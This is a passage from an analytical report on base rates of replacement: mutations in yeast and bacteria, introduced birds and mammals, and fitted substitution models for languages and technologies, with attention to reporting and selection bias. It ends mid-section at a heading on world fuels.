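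The clearest comparison comes from ten of the populations that, by accident, started with the same mutation, in the gene PDR5, at a frequency of 15%. The mutation reached fixation in three, rose above 50% and then went extinct in two, and quickly went extinct in the other five. Even in the smaller populations, 15% was about 15,000 copies, far too many to be lost by ordinary chance. The logistic equation with a fixed s predicts the same outcome in all ten, but someone who saw only the three completed turnovers would have no reason to doubt it.

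### Lineages too rare to see

The two yeast studies missed anything that stayed below their detection limits. Levy, Blundell and colleagues detected much rarer lineages in *Quantitative evolutionary dynamics using high-resolution lineage tracking* (2015) by inserting about 500,000 random DNA barcodes into a yeast population, each marking a separate lineage. They grew two replicates for about 168 generations and counted the barcodes by sequencing. Each replicate passed through a bottleneck of about 70 million cells at every transfer.

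In the first replicate, about 25,000 mutations with an advantage above 2% had become established by generation 112, meaning they were past the rare phase and had at least roughly 1/s copies, where s is the mutation's advantage. About 20,000 of them had advantages between 2% and 5%, and these drove the population's early improvement. But by generation 112, about 100 mutations with advantages above 10% were driving further gains. By generation 132, the 2–5% group had shrunk to a small fraction of the population.

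The experiment was too short to observe fixation, but because the yeast didn't exchange genes, at most one barcode could eventually take over the population. If one did, at least 24,999 of the 25,000 established mutations would have been in losing lineages, unless some shared the winner's barcode. If lineages coexisted instead, none would reach fixation.

The success rate therefore depends heavily on how common a newcomer must become to count as a success. In the 2011 study, sterile cells reached a share of at least 50% in 13 cases, including the eight sweeps.

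| Study | Newcomers counted | Share needed to count | Number counted | Number fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang, Botstein and Desai | Sterile mutants | 0.1% | 221 | 8 (3.6%) |
| Lang, Botstein and Desai | Sterile mutants | 50% | 13 | 8 (62%) |
| Lang, Rice and colleagues | All detected mutations | about 10% | 1,020 | 253 (25%) |

The first two rows describe the same eight sweeps from one experiment. Counting newcomers only once they are already prominent raises the apparent success rate from 3.6% to 62%, even though the count includes every failure above the prominence threshold.

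The measured failure rate also depends on how failure is defined. *Adaptation to High Ethanol Reveals Complex Evolutionary Pathways* reports 1,637 mutations in yeast grown in six reactors. Only 117 (7%) had disappeared by the last samples, and in another count, 101 had fallen by more than 10% from their peak. Neither number measures the share that failed to reach fixation, because a mutation can persist without taking over.

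### Advantages that shrink as a type becomes common

In clonal interference, a newcomer loses because something fitter appears. It can also stall without a fitter rival if its advantage depends on being rare, which geneticists call negative frequency-dependent selection. In the simplest version, the advantage falls steadily from s to zero as the newcomer's share x approaches some level x*:

dx/dt = s x(1 − x)(1 − x/x*)

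The newcomer gains share below x* and loses it above, so the two lineages coexist. While x is far below x*, the last factor is close to 1 and the curve is almost identical to that of ordinary logistic replacement. If x* is 40% and s is 2%, the newcomer still has a 1.95% advantage at a share of 1%. The stall would therefore be hard to predict from data on the early rise.

*Can You Sequence Ecology?* describes ten populations of the bacterium *E. coli* that fed on a mixture of glucose and acetate and each evolved the same two types. One type grows faster on glucose but is slow to switch to acetate, while the other grows more slowly on glucose but can switch at once. As one type becomes more common, it leaves unused more of the opportunity to grow that favors the other. Either type can therefore invade when it is rare, and the two reach a stable balance.

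Coexistence can also develop on a single food source. Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment (LTEE) began in 1988 with 12 populations of *E. coli*, which had reached 75,000 generations by 2023. *Evolution and stability of complex microbial communities driven by trade-offs* describes how researchers accidentally discovered two types in one culture when they noticed that one formed large colonies and the other small ones. The two types coexisted for thousands of generations while both kept evolving.

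Good, McDonald and colleagues (2017), in *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations*, sequenced all 12 populations at 500-generation intervals. *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection* (2024), which reanalyses data from the experiment, reports prominent clonal interference in nine of the 12. In some populations, separate groups coexisted for more than 10,000 generations, while mutations continued to fix within each group but not across the whole population. According to the paper, clonal interference is unlikely to explain such long coexistence, and ecological interactions are a more likely cause. Other researchers have directly demonstrated such interactions in one population.

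As with the squirrels, the result depends on whether turnovers are counted within groups or between them, because each group contains a series of completed turnovers but no group replaced its neighbour. It also depends on how long the study runs. *Molecular Evolutionary Dynamics of Energy Limited Microorganisms* reports that new groups took about 16,000 generations on average to emerge in the LTEE. It found no coexisting groups in its own bacterial populations after about 3,000 generations, but notes that some might have formed later. Coexistence is therefore common in some experiments and absent from others, and no single rate applies to all of them.

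### Changed conditions

A newcomer's advantage can also change when its surroundings change. Coop and Ralph (2011), in *Patterns of neutral diversity under general models of selective sweeps*, suggest that fluctuating environments and changing genetic backgrounds may often prevent favoured variants from going straight to fixation. In these partial sweeps, a variant rises rapidly but stops at an intermediate share or later declines.

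*Two modes of evolution shape bacterial strain diversity in the mammalian gut* tracked *E. coli* that invaded the guts of mice. In four mice without a resident strain of *E. coli*, the invaders split into types that coexisted for more than 6,000 generations. In three mice with a resident strain, the invaders instead went through repeated sweeps, along with gene transfer between bacteria. The sample is small, but the difference suggests that the other organisms present can affect whether lineages mostly coexist or mostly replace one another. The results also extend the evidence beyond laboratory flasks, though still only for bacteria.

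### Sexual populations

Sexual reproduction should make clonal interference weaker. Mating reshuffles genes, so a favoured mutation can move out of an unfit lineage and two favoured mutations can end up in the same individual. On this reasoning alone, complete sweeps should be more common in animals than in asexual yeast.

Results from fruit flies did not match this expectation. In *Genome-wide analysis of a long-term evolution experiment with Drosophila*, Burke, Dunham and colleagues (2010) examined the genomes of five populations after about 600 generations of selection for fast development. They found evidence of strong selection, but not the pattern left by a classic sweep, in which a single new mutation rises to fixation. Under the logistic equation, a variant with a 1.5% advantage would rise from 1% to 99% in frequency over 600 generations, so lack of time explains the result only if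 most advantages were smaller or shrank along the way.

Selection may instead have acted on variants that were already fairly common, which a journal-club review from the University of Lausanne (2012) considers more consistent with the data. The review also raises the possibility that flies accidentally migrated between the five populations, which would mean they were not independent replicates. *Fly study solves scientific riddle* (UCI News) reports that the researchers concluded that sexual and asexual organisms evolve differently. The yeast percentages are therefore a poor guide to rates in animals.

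A shorter fly experiment by Orozco-terWengel and colleagues also found few fixations. Denim and Tweed's *Many genes, but two major roads to adaptation* (2012) reports that thousands of variants became significantly more common over 37 generations. But of the 2,000 that changed most, only about ten (0.5%) reached or nearly reached fixation. Lack of time is a much stronger explanation here, because a variant would need an advantage of about 12% to rise from 10% to 90% frequency in 37 generations.

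Outside the laboratory, geneticists usually have only present-day genomes, in which a partial sweep can resemble a complete one. Coop and Ralph calculated how a sweep affects genetic diversity at nearby sites, which mating gradually separates from the favoured variant. If this happens at rate r per generation, and two variants rise identically for the first T generations, the probabilities of any given effect on a nearby lineage's ancestry differ by at most e^(−rT). With r = 1% and T = 500, the difference is at most 0.7 percentage points, even if one variant later reached fixation and the other disappeared. A geneticist who assumed that every trace of a sweep came from a completed one would therefore count some stalled or reversed replacements as complete.

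## How often do introduced species establish, spread and displace residents?

Ecologists who study introduced species depend on records made at the time, whereas yeast researchers can retrieve losing lineages from the freezer. The most extensive records are of birds, because Europeans released many species abroad during and after colonial expansion. They often did this through acclimatisation societies, clubs that imported animals their members wanted to see in the wild.

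Ecologists divide invasion into introduction, establishment and spread. A species is introduced when people release it outside its native range or let it escape there. An established species is called invasive once it has spread substantially from where it was introduced, although some researchers reserve the word for species that also do harm. A species can pass through all three stages without displacing any resident, so the success rates ecologists usually report are not rates of completed turnover.

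### The reporting filter

Suppose that a fraction p of all introductions succeed. Each success has a chance r_s of entering the records, and each failure has a chance r_f. Out of n introductions, the records will contain about n p r_s successes and n(1 − p) r_f failures. Dividing the first number by the second gives

observed odds = [p/(1 − p)] × (r_s/r_f)

The observed odds of success equal the true odds multiplied by the chance that a success is recorded divided by the chance that a failure is recorded. This ratio measures how strongly reporting favors successes. If the true success rate is 10%, the true odds are 1 to 9. If the records include every success but only one failure in twenty, the ratio is 20, the observed odds are 20 to 9, and the success rate appears to be 69%.

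The number of introductions, n, cancels out, so a larger archive with the same filter gives the same wrong estimate. A sparse archive can still give an accurate one if it omits successes and failures at the same rate.

Rodriguez-Cabal, Williamson and Simberloff (2012), in *Overestimation of establishment success of non-native birds in Hawaii and Britain*, compared data on birds introduced to the two places with data from an earlier study. They concluded that researchers overestimate how often birds establish because failed introductions are missing from the data. They also found that estimates of the invasion rate are too high, because people report invasive species more often than established species that don't spread. A comparison of two places is good evidence for the direction of the bias, but the size of the bias could be quite different elsewhere.

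The Hawaiian records also show why failures are hard to count. Moulton, Miller and Tillman (2001) report in *Patterns of Success Among Introduced Birds in the Hawaiian Islands* that at least 140 bird species were introduced to the six main islands. One was the wood duck, whose history is given in the Bishop Museum's *The Birds of the Hawaiian Islands*. Several wood ducks released in a memorial park on Oahu around 1970 reportedly did not survive. Others may have nested on Oahu in the late 1970s, and some released near Kona, on the island of Hawaii, apparently bred. Observers were still reporting one or two birds at a time in 2004. A worldwide list of established birds would probably omit all of this. An analyst who included the wood duck would have to decide whether its history was one contact event or several, and whether a few seasons of breeding counted as a success.

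Zenni and Nuñez (2012), in *The elephant in the room*, found that researchers often ignore failed introductions or treat them as anecdotes. They reviewed cases in which a species that is invasive in one place failed in another. The recurring explanations included too few founders, unsuitable physical conditions, genetic constraints, the absence of partner species that the newcomer needed, and resistance from resident species. A failed introduction therefore does not always mean that residents kept the newcomer out. Zenni and Nuñez also warn that ignoring failures can mislead researchers about which traits make a species invasive, the same problem that Geddes found in research on economic growth.

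Moulton and Cropper (2014), in *A comparison of success rates of introduced passeriform birds*, studied 19th-century releases of perching birds in New Zealand, Australia and the United States. For the 13 species released in all three countries, the pattern of success and failure differed significantly between countries. A success rate from one country may therefore be a poor estimate for another, even if the records are complete.

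### Small releases that seemed to succeed

The formula for the filter assumes that the recorded successes happened as described. King and Reed (2016), in *Successful population establishment from small introductions appears to be less common than believed*, checked this for birds that had supposedly established from a single release of fewer than 30 individuals. Such cases are surprising because chance alone should eliminate most populations of that size. Ecologists usually take these cases from large compendia instead of the original reports. King and Reed traced 23 of them, involving 17 species, to the original reports and scored the evidence for how many birds were released and whether any others had joined them.

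Only two of the 23 cases held up. One was the island canary on Midway, in the Hawaiian chain, where people released 11 to 14 birds in 1910. The canaries raised about 60 young in their first wild breeding season, but residents helped them a lot by removing the cats beforehand and keeping feeders stocked for years. The other was the Eurasian tree sparrow in St. Louis, which apparently descends from 20 to 24 birds released in 1870.

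Among the remaining cases, the compendia implied that Australian magpies established in Auckland from ten birds released in 1867 and one more in 1870, but there were at least six other releases in New Zealand within a decade. For the red-whiskered bulbul in Florida, earlier researchers had worked backwards from the later population to get the figure of 10 to 20 founders. They chose a number that gave a believable growth rate, so using it to estimate the growth rate would only recover their assumption. One compendium reported that the crested myna was "certainly known" in British Columbia in 1894, while the original source had "certainly unknown".

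In most of the 21 rejected cases, the species did establish, but from an unknown number of birds. Underestimating that number makes small groups look more likely to succeed than they are, and it also exaggerates how fast they grow. A population that reaches 100,000 has multiplied by 10,000 if it started from 10 birds, but by only 200 if it started from 500. Over the same period, the estimated growth rate would be about 1.7 times as high with 10 founders.

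Other evidence is more favorable to small releases. *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions* reports a mean success rate of 28% for 227 releases of 2 to 10 birds and 34% for releases of 11 to 100 birds, a difference that was not significant. (Propagule pressure means the number of individuals released and the number of releases.) But this comparison depends on recorded release sizes, which King and Reed found unreliable. They recommend excluding introductions whose size is unknown or poorly documented.

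Limiting the analysis to introductions with known propagule pressure would shrink the data considerably. Cassey, Blackburn and colleagues (2004) report in *Global patterns of introduction effort and establishment success in birds* that nobody recorded it for most introductions. The records from New Zealand, on which several influential analyses rely, are also in dispute. Pipek and colleagues (2015) discuss two articles that claimed to have found previously unreported shipments of birds from Europe, and note that other researchers had already cited these claims as proof that earlier work was unreliable.

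### The tens rule

The best-known estimate of how often introduced species succeed is the tens rule, which Mark Williamson, one of the researchers in the study of Hawaii and Britain, developed in the 1980s and 1990s. Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues (2012), in *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining*, describe three steps: about 10% of the species that people transport abroad escape or are released, about 10% of those establish, and about 10% of the established species become invasive. Williamson allowed a range of 5% to 20% at each step. About one introduced species in 100 would then become invasive, with a range from one in 400 if the last two rates are both 5% to one in 25 if they are both 20%.

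Studies of vertebrates have found much higher rates. Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, traced exchanges between the two continents and found that about half of introduced species established and about half of those spread. Jeschke (2008), in *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds*, found that worldwide, on average, 79% of introduced mammals and 50% of introduced birds had established, and 63% of the established mammals and 34% of the established birds had become invasive. Multiplying these averages suggests that about half of introduced mammals and 17% of introduced birds became invasive, compared with 1% under the tens rule.

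Rodriguez-Cabal, Williamson and Simberloff object that such tests are inadequate because many failed introductions are never recorded. The formula shows how strong this recording bias would have to be for the rule to hold despite these tests. The last two columns of the table give the required ratio of recording chances, r_s/r_f. The table includes the averages for amphibians and reptiles from *Global assessment of establishment success for amphibian and reptile invaders* (Ferreira, Callahan and colleagues, 2012).

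| Group | Reported establishment rate | Ratio needed if the true rate is 10% | Ratio needed if the true rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals (Jeschke) | 79% | 34 | 15 |
| Amphibians (Ferreira and colleagues) | 67% | 18 | 8 |
| Reptiles (Ferreira and colleagues) | 62% | 15 | 7 |
| Birds (Jeschke) | 50% | 9 | 4 |

For birds, a fairly ordinary recording bias would be enough to explain the observed rate. If the true rate were 20%, the top of Williamson's range, people would only need to record successes four times as often as failures. This seems quite possible, since a few escaped ducks can easily disappear unrecorded. For mammals, the records would have to omit at least 14 of every 15 failures, which is harder to believe of large animals that people shipped across an ocean and released deliberately. The objection therefore weakens the evidence against the tens rule without providing evidence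 for it. Jeschke acknowledges several limitations of his data, including the lack of worldwide information on propagule pressure.

Ferreira and colleagues' data do include many failures, with 206 successful and 165 failed introduction records for amphibians and 560 successful and 641 failed records for reptiles. Pooling these records gives success rates of 56% and 47%, well below the averages of 67% and 62% in the table. An average can exceed the pooled rate when it weights each species or place equally, because a species with a single successful record then counts as much as one with fifteen failures in twenty records. Success rates were also lower, though still above 10%, in Europe and North America, where Ferreira and colleagues presume that the data are good. A reporting filter would produce this difference, but colder climates could too.

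The choice of unit can change a rate much more. In *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions*, Wang and Liu (2021) used 9,899 successful and 2,370 failed introduction records for 247 bird species, a success rate of 81%. Jeschke's figure for birds is 50%. But the 81% is a share of population records, about 50 per species, so a bird that established in many places is counted many times. The atlas that supplied the data has 27,723 records, but Wang and Liu could calculate success rates from only 18,544 of them. They were studying why some birds do better than others, for which the overall percentage matters less. The number of founders was the most important factor they compared, ahead of the birds' ability to find new foods and new ways of feeding.

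Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues also reviewed published tests of the tens rule. Only 28% of 74 tests supported it, and support was weaker for vertebrates than for plants and invertebrates. The reviewers counted a rate between 5% and 20% as support and a rate above 25% as evidence against the rule, but they scored a rate below 5% as "undecided", so a study could contradict the rule only by finding too many successes.

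The same review raises the possibility of a second filter, on studies rather than introductions. For all six invasion hypotheses it covered, early studies were more supportive than recent ones. The difference was 10 percentage points for the tens rule and 41 for the idea that invaders help further invaders to establish. Journals may prefer supporting evidence while a hypothesis is new, or researchers may begin with the organisms in which an effect is strongest. A forecaster who relies on the most famous invasions has the same problem, because those invasions became famous by being extreme.

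All of these rates cover only species that people had already introduced. Jeschke and Strayer also measured introduction itself and found that only about 5% of native vertebrates had been introduced in either direction between Europe and North America. If half of those established and half of the established species spread, one in four introduced vertebrates became invasive on the other continent, but only about one in 80 of all native vertebrates did. The one-in-four rate applies to a species that has already arrived, while the one-in-80 rate also depends on which species people chose to transport, and those choices were not random. In Hawaii, 79% of the deliberately introduced bird species came from just three orders: perching birds, pigeons and the group that includes pheasants and quail.

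### When a fuller count raises the rate

Correcting for missing cases can raise the estimated success rate as well as lower it. If people are twice as likely to record a failure as a success, a true success rate of 50% appears as 33%. This could happen where officials log every deliberate release but nobody notices small populations that survive in remote places.

Censoring can also make introduced species look less successful than they are, because a count may end before they spread. *Biological invasions*, a global review of alien species, reports that new records of alien birds and invertebrates in Europe and Central Asia have risen sharply in recent decades. Many of these species have had little time to spread, so a survey today would list them as established but not invasive. Some of them will probably become invasive later.

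Better data have raised the estimated share of established plants that become invasive. The tens rule drew on small groups of plant species in Britain and Australia. Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024), in *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems*, assembled a database of 9,501 established plants and 2,924 invasive ones. They found that 17% of established plants were invasive at the country scale and 25% at the continental scale. The 17% figure is still within Williamson's range, but Pfadenhauer and Bradley advise practitioners to reject the rule for plants because the rates are often twice what it predicts.

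Part of the difference between 17% and 25% may come from the geographic scale at which invasions are counted. A plant that establishes in five countries on one continent and becomes invasive in one of them has a success rate of 20% by country but 100% by continent. Both figures are correct, but a forecaster who applied the continental figure to a single country would expect too many invasions.

Pfadenhauer and Bradley also found higher invasion rates in the tropics, especially on tropical islands. Ecologists often expect lower rates there because tropical communities have many resident species that might keep newcomers out. But when Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues reviewed other research, only 29% of 129 tests supported the hypothesis that diverse communities resist invaders better.

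### Forty years of waterbirds

Selection bias disappears if observers survey every site every year and record the arrivals that fail. Oro and Tirabassi (2026), in *Stochastic colonization, transient and boom–bust dynamics shape invasions by native taxa*, had data close to this ideal. They analysed 47 waterbird species in 53 wetlands in eastern Spain from 1984 to 2023. Staff visited the wetlands almost daily in each breeding season and counted nests and breeding pairs. Hunting, drainage and pollution had left the wetlands with few birds before the study began, and native birds returned once the authorities protected the wetlands.

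Birds bred in 640 of the 2,491 possible combinations of 47 species and 53 wetlands. Oro and Tirabassi classed a species as abundant in a wetland if its yearly counts of breeding females added up to at least 1,000 over the whole period. Only 102 of the 640 combinations (16%) met this threshold. The other 538 were mostly small, intermittent colonisations. Oro and Tirabassi estimate that about 20% of colonisations lasted and the rest ended in local extinction.

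The threshold is arbitrary, as they acknowledge, and is biased against small wetlands. A population of 20 females that bred every year for 40 years would total only 800 and count as unsuccessful, which may help explain why no colonisation of a wetland smaller than 200 hectares counted as a success. However, the success rate would be lower if each attempt counted separately, because many species arrived, disappeared and came back. Oro and Tirabassi's analysis of how long the unsuccessful colonisations lasted has 960 data points. If each is one attempt and each abundant population is one success, only about 10% of attempts succeeded.

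The unsuccessful colonisations lasted 4.3 years on average, and their durations roughly followed an exponential distribution, which means that the chance of disappearing was about 21% every year, however long the birds had already been present. On that basis, if researchers had visited only once every ten years, they would have caught about 39% of the failed colonisations, because the others would have begun and ended between visits. They would have caught all the populations that lasted longer than ten years. Successes would therefore be about 2.6 times as likely to be recorded as failures, and a true success rate of 20% would appear as 39%, even if the survey was competent and did not favour successes.

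These were native birds returning to places where most of them had probably lived before, so the results apply only partly to alien species. Oro and Tirabassi argue that native and alien colonizations are similar within a single wetland, where a few arrivals must survive and multiply in new conditions, but they do not expect the sources of the arrivals or the connections between populations to be similar. The finding that many failures were short and easily missed should therefore apply to alien species better than the 20% figure does. An alien species might do better than a native one because it has left its enemies behind or because people released it in large numbers, or worse because the climate doesn't suit it. The study has little bearing on how often newcomers displace residents, because the wetlands had few residents to displace.

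### Boom and bust

An introduced population can grow rapidly and then fall to a much lower level, a pattern ecologists call boom and bust. The crested myna, an Asian bird, was introduced to Vancouver in the late 1890s. According to King and Reed, it reached about 20,000 birds in the late 1920s, then declined until it died out in 2003. A researcher classifying introductions in 1930 would have had good reason to call it a success. King and Reed ask whether a population that persisted for a century should count as a success, and suggest that definitions of success should include a time frame.

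Researchers disagree about how common such reversals are, partly because few have followed enough populations for long enough. Oro and Tirabassi examined the question using the 102 abundant waterbird populations. They used a statistical method to divide each population's history into periods with different average numbers, then classified the sequence of periods.

| Pattern | Share of the 102 abundant populations |
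|---|---|
| One boom and bust | 62% |
| Several booms and busts | 15% |
| Continuing rise | 15% |
| Continuing decline | 7% |
| Other | 2% |

Boom and bust accounted for 77% of the 102 populations that Oro and Tirabassi analysed. Their definition is broad, since any period with higher numbers than the periods before and after it counts as a boom. They also applied a stricter definition, in which a population starts below 10 pairs a year, averages more than 50 at its peak and ends below half of the peak. Only 13 populations (13%) met it. They also left out the 538 less abundant populations, so the 77% applies only to newcomers that had already succeeded for a time.

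Logistic growth would appear in the table as a continuing rise, so at most 15% of these successful colonisations followed the curve that simple replacement models assume. Species with longer generations were more likely to keep rising, possibly because their numbers respond less to a bad year. After 40 years, or three to eight generations, the wetlands as a whole had still not stabilised.

A population can crash in one place without declining overall. Oro and Tirabassi checked whether birds that left one wetland had moved to another. They found clear evidence of this for only one species, the slender-billed gull, which alternated between two wetlands 20 kilometres apart. Someone who studied either wetland alone would have recorded repeated reversals, although the gulls were still nearby. The other species do not seem to have moved within the study area when they declined, but they could have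 gone elsewhere.

When an introduced species booms and then declines, residents may suffer most during the boom. A resident that survives until the decline may recover, as red squirrels have in parts of Ireland, but one that has already disappeared can return only from somewhere else. A replacement model fitted to the boom would predict that the resident disappears in both cases.

### From spread to displacement

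The rates of establishment and spread limit how often introduced species can replace residents. If a newcomer has to spread before it can displace a resident, Jeschke's averages imply that at most 17% of introduced birds and about half of introduced mammals could have displaced one. The true shares must be lower unless every invasive species eliminates a resident. Most established species do not, so establishment usually leads to what this report calls coexistence. Liu, Essl and colleagues (2024), in *Regional invasion history and land use shape the prevalence of non-native species*, describe most established non-native species as inconspicuous additions to the species already present, while a sizable minority cause considerable damage.

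Pfadenhauer, DiRenzo and Bradley (2024), in *Human activity drives establishment, but not invasion, of non-native plants on islands*, found that the number of plants people bring in matters more for establishment than for invasion, or later spread. Diverse habitats and a warm climate create opportunities for both. A high establishment rate may therefore mainly reflect how many plants people brought in, so it is not a sound measure of how well newcomers compete with residents.

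The displacement rate also depends on what is counted. If an introduced bird eliminates one of an island's 100 resident bird species and coexists with the other 99, the rate is 100% per introduction but 1% per pair of newcomer and resident. Replacement models such as the Lotka–Volterra equations describe a single pair, so the rate per pair is the relevant one. A study that reports only whether an invasion caused any extinction will give a much higher figure than the rate per pair.

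Extinction rates also vary greatly between kinds of newcomer. Ivey, Colvin and colleagues (2019), in *Reduced vertebrate diversity independent of spatial scale following feral swine invasions*, summarise earlier research as showing that vertebrate invaders commonly cause extinctions, while plant and invertebrate invaders rarely do. Earlier studies had also found that invasions tend to reduce the number of species in small areas but increase it in large ones. This can happen when newcomers displace residents from particular sites but not from the whole region, which then gains a species and loses none. Ivey and colleagues did not find this pattern for feral pigs. They counted native vertebrates in forest fragments that ranged in area over four orders of magnitude, and the pigs were associated with lower diversity whatever the size of the fragment.

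Vertebrate invaders do much of their damage by eating residents rather than competing with them. Stoats brought to New Zealand to control rabbits failed to do so, but killed so many native birds that they contributed to the decline or extinction of several species. Mongooses had a similar effect on tropical islands, where planters had hoped they would control rats in the sugarcane. The newcomers did not take over the ecological role of the residents that disappeared. Stoats live differently from the birds they killed, so the birds' food and nesting sites were left for other species.

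A competition equation is the wrong model for extinctions caused by predation or disease. In the Lotka–Volterra competition equations, residents hold newcomers back, so newcomers do better as residents disappear. A predator depends on its prey and may decline once it has eaten most of them, unless it can switch to other food. A newcomer that carries a pathogen without harm, as grey squirrels carry squirrelpox, can eliminate residents even where it is only a slightly better competitor. Extinctions of either kind are therefore weak evidence about how often newcomers win by competition. Anyone who uses the figures for invasive mammals to reason about another subject, such as AI takeover, would need to decide which of these mechanisms the comparison is about.

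The contrast between vertebrates and plants roughly indicates how much competition contributes. Introduced plants don't prey on resident plants and affect them largely by competing for light, water and space. If competition alone often eliminated residents, extinctions should be common after plant invasions, but they are rare. However, plants may take longer to disappear. Individual trees can live for centuries, and a few survivors or buried seeds can keep a species alive long after an invader has taken over most of its habitat. The low extinction rate for plants is therefore partly due to censoring, and it could rise without new introductions.

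## How have fitted replacement models fared as forecasts?

Forecasters rarely have a full count of the newcomers that succeeded and those that failed. They usually fit an equation to a replacement that is complete or under way and extend the curve. Three well-known models of this kind are old enough to compare with later events: one for declining languages, one for technologies and fuels, and one for the grey squirrel in Britain. All three closely matched the data they were fitted to.

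### Two languages, no bilinguals

Abrams and Strogatz (2003), in *Modelling the dynamics of language death*, treat two languages as competitors for speakers. Everyone speaks exactly one of them and can meet everyone else. Language X has a share x of the population and a status s between 0 and 1, which reflects the social and economic opportunities open to its speakers. The other language has status 1 − s. People switch to X at a rate c s x^a and away from it at a rate c(1 − s)(1 − x)^a, so

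dx/dt = c s(1 − x)x^a − c(1 − s)x(1 − x)^a

The exponent a measures how strongly a language's attraction depends on its number of speakers. Factoring the equation shows why the two languages cannot last together:

dx/dt = c x(1 − x)[s x^(a−1) − (1 − s)(1 − x)^(a−1)]

If a is above 1, the bracket is negative when X is rare and positive when X is common. It is zero at a single share in between, where

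x/(1 − x) = [(1 − s)/s]^(1/(a−1))

The languages are in balance at that share, but gaining a few speakers makes X grow further, and losing a few makes it shrink further. Which language wins therefore depends on the starting numbers, as in the last row of the Lotka–Volterra table. Abrams and Strogatz estimated a at 1.31 on average. With that exponent, a language with a status of 0.40 survives only if at least 79% of people speak it, and one with a status of 0.26 needs at least 97%.

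If a is below 1, the signs reverse, so a language that has become rare recovers and both languages persist. Abrams and Strogatz ruled this out by assuming that switching rates vary smoothly with x, which excludes values of a below 1 because x^a then has an infinite slope at zero. Their 42 estimates of a had a standard deviation of 0.25. If the estimates were roughly normally distributed, four or five would have fallen below 1, where the equation gives coexistence.

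The 42 estimates came from regions of Peru, Scotland, Wales, Bolivia, Ireland and Alsace-Lorraine, each with an endangered language. Some series combined several censuses, and others relied on the ages of speakers in one recent census. For Quechua in Huánuco, Peru, the researchers reconstructed the decline from the share of Catholic masses offered in the language. They fitted c, s, a and the starting share to each series. A curve with four free parameters can fit most smooth declines, so a good fit is weak evidence that the decline will continue to zero.

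Abrams and Strogatz acknowledge that bilingual societies exist, but suggest that most consist of communities that used to live apart and have only recently begun to mix, so competition has just started. They also cite French in Quebec, where policy, education and advertising slowed the language's decline. When they let status respond to a language's decline, their model produced a stable bilingual society. The prediction of certain extinction therefore applies only while status stays fixed.

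### Speakers who keep both languages

Galicia, in northwest Spain, does not fit the picture of two separate communities. Most people there speak both Galician and Castilian Spanish, alongside smaller groups who speak only one. Mira and Paredes (2005), in *Interlinguistic similarity and language death dynamics*, added a bilingual group to the model. If x is the share speaking only Galician, y the share speaking only Castilian and s the status of Galician, then

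dx/dt = c[(1 − k)s(1 − x)(1 − y)^a − (1 − s)x(1 − x)^a]

dy/dt = c[(1 − k)(1 − s)(1 − y)(1 − x)^a − s y(1 − y)^a]

The new quantity k, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of language learners who keep their first language. Mira and Paredes interpret it as the similarity of the two languages, since a Galician speaker can learn Castilian far more easily than a Quechua speaker can. In the original model, one language gains a speaker only when the other loses one. When k is close to 1, hardly anyone gives up a language, so both can gain speakers at once.

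Their numerical work showed that each status has a minimum k, below which the lower-status language dies out and above which a bilingual group survives. Otero-Espinar, Seoane and colleagues (2013) later analysed the equations rigorously in *Analytic solution of a model of language competition with bilingualism* and also found both outcomes.

Which side Galicia falls on is less reassuring. Mira and Paredes fitted a = 1.50, k = 0.80 and a status of 0.26 for Galician. For the Castilian-only group to stop growing at those values, the second equation requires

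y(1 − y)^0.5 = 0.57(1 − x)^1.5

The left side can never exceed 0.385, so the condition fails unless at least 23% of people speak only Galician. In the model, that group shrinks too, unless it already includes almost everyone. With the fitted values, the model therefore ends with a population that speaks only Castilian. Coexistence would need a k of about 0.86, or a Galician status of about one third. At a status of 0.40, the model can settle with about 60% of people bilingual, 32% speaking only Castilian and 8% speaking only Galician.

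Mira and Paredes used only data from before 1978, when political support, including official status, began to raise Galician's standing. A modest rise could have moved Galicia across the threshold, but their fit can't show whether it did. Their model was also fitted to past Galician data, so its match to those data isn't a successful forecast.

*Is the coexistence of Catalan and Spanish possible in Catalonia?* (2018) applies the same equations to another pair of related languages, and reports that coexistence usually requires a high k and fairly equal prestige. *Modeling two-language competition dynamics* (2012) points out that people may become bilingual easily for reasons other than similarity. This matters for forecasting because k then depends on grammar but also on schools, jobs and law, and may change as quickly as those do.

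The original model's main fault was that its equation left out people who speak both languages. This was hard to notice because the sample consisted of endangered languages, so it contained no stable pair to contradict the prediction. Both versions also treat status as constant, which is a problem when conditions change.

### Technologies past the first few percent

Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, proposed a rule for how one technology replaces another, and reported that it fitted a wide variety of substitutions remarkably well. If f is the newcomer's market share, then

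ln[f/(1 − f)] = αt + β

This is the logistic equation in terms of odds, where α is the newcomer's advantage. The S-shaped curve becomes a straight line on a log-odds scale, so two good data points are enough to draw the curve for the whole replacement.

Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979), in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, state the assumption behind these models: once a new technology has taken a few percent of the market, it will replace the old one completely. The examples they reproduce from Fisher and Pry's work include steel, turpentine and paints. In the steel example, the basic oxygen furnace replaces older ways of making steel, and data from West Germany and the United States fall on the same line. Open-hearth furnaces, one of the older methods, have since disappeared from both countries, as forecast. But basic oxygen furnaces did not keep the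 American market, and electric furnaces now make most of the country's steel.

Marchetti and Nakicenovic also credit earlier studies. Zvi Griliches found in 1957 that hybrid corn replaced traditional seed along similar curves in different American states, though the start dates and durations varied. Edwin Mansfield studied the spread of 12 innovations in four industries. These regularities are real, and knowing about them would have helped a manufacturer of traditional corn seed.

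The weak point is the rule for entering the sample, which counts newcomers only after they become prominent and so raises their apparent success rate, as with the yeast mutations. In Germany, oil supplied about 1% of energy for roughly half a century before it jumped to 3% in the 1930s and later became dominant. Marchetti and Nakicenovic take this as evidence that logistic growth starts only after a newcomer has a few percent of the market. An analyst in 1925 would have recorded a stalled replacement, and the stall now counts as a preliminary phase because oil later succeeded. A technology that stayed at 1% would never have been counted as a substitution.

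Modis (2024) writes in *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century* that Fisher and Pry themselves warned that some substitutions may stop short of full replacement because parts of a market are "locked". A straight line on the log-odds scale cannot represent this.

### The world's fuels

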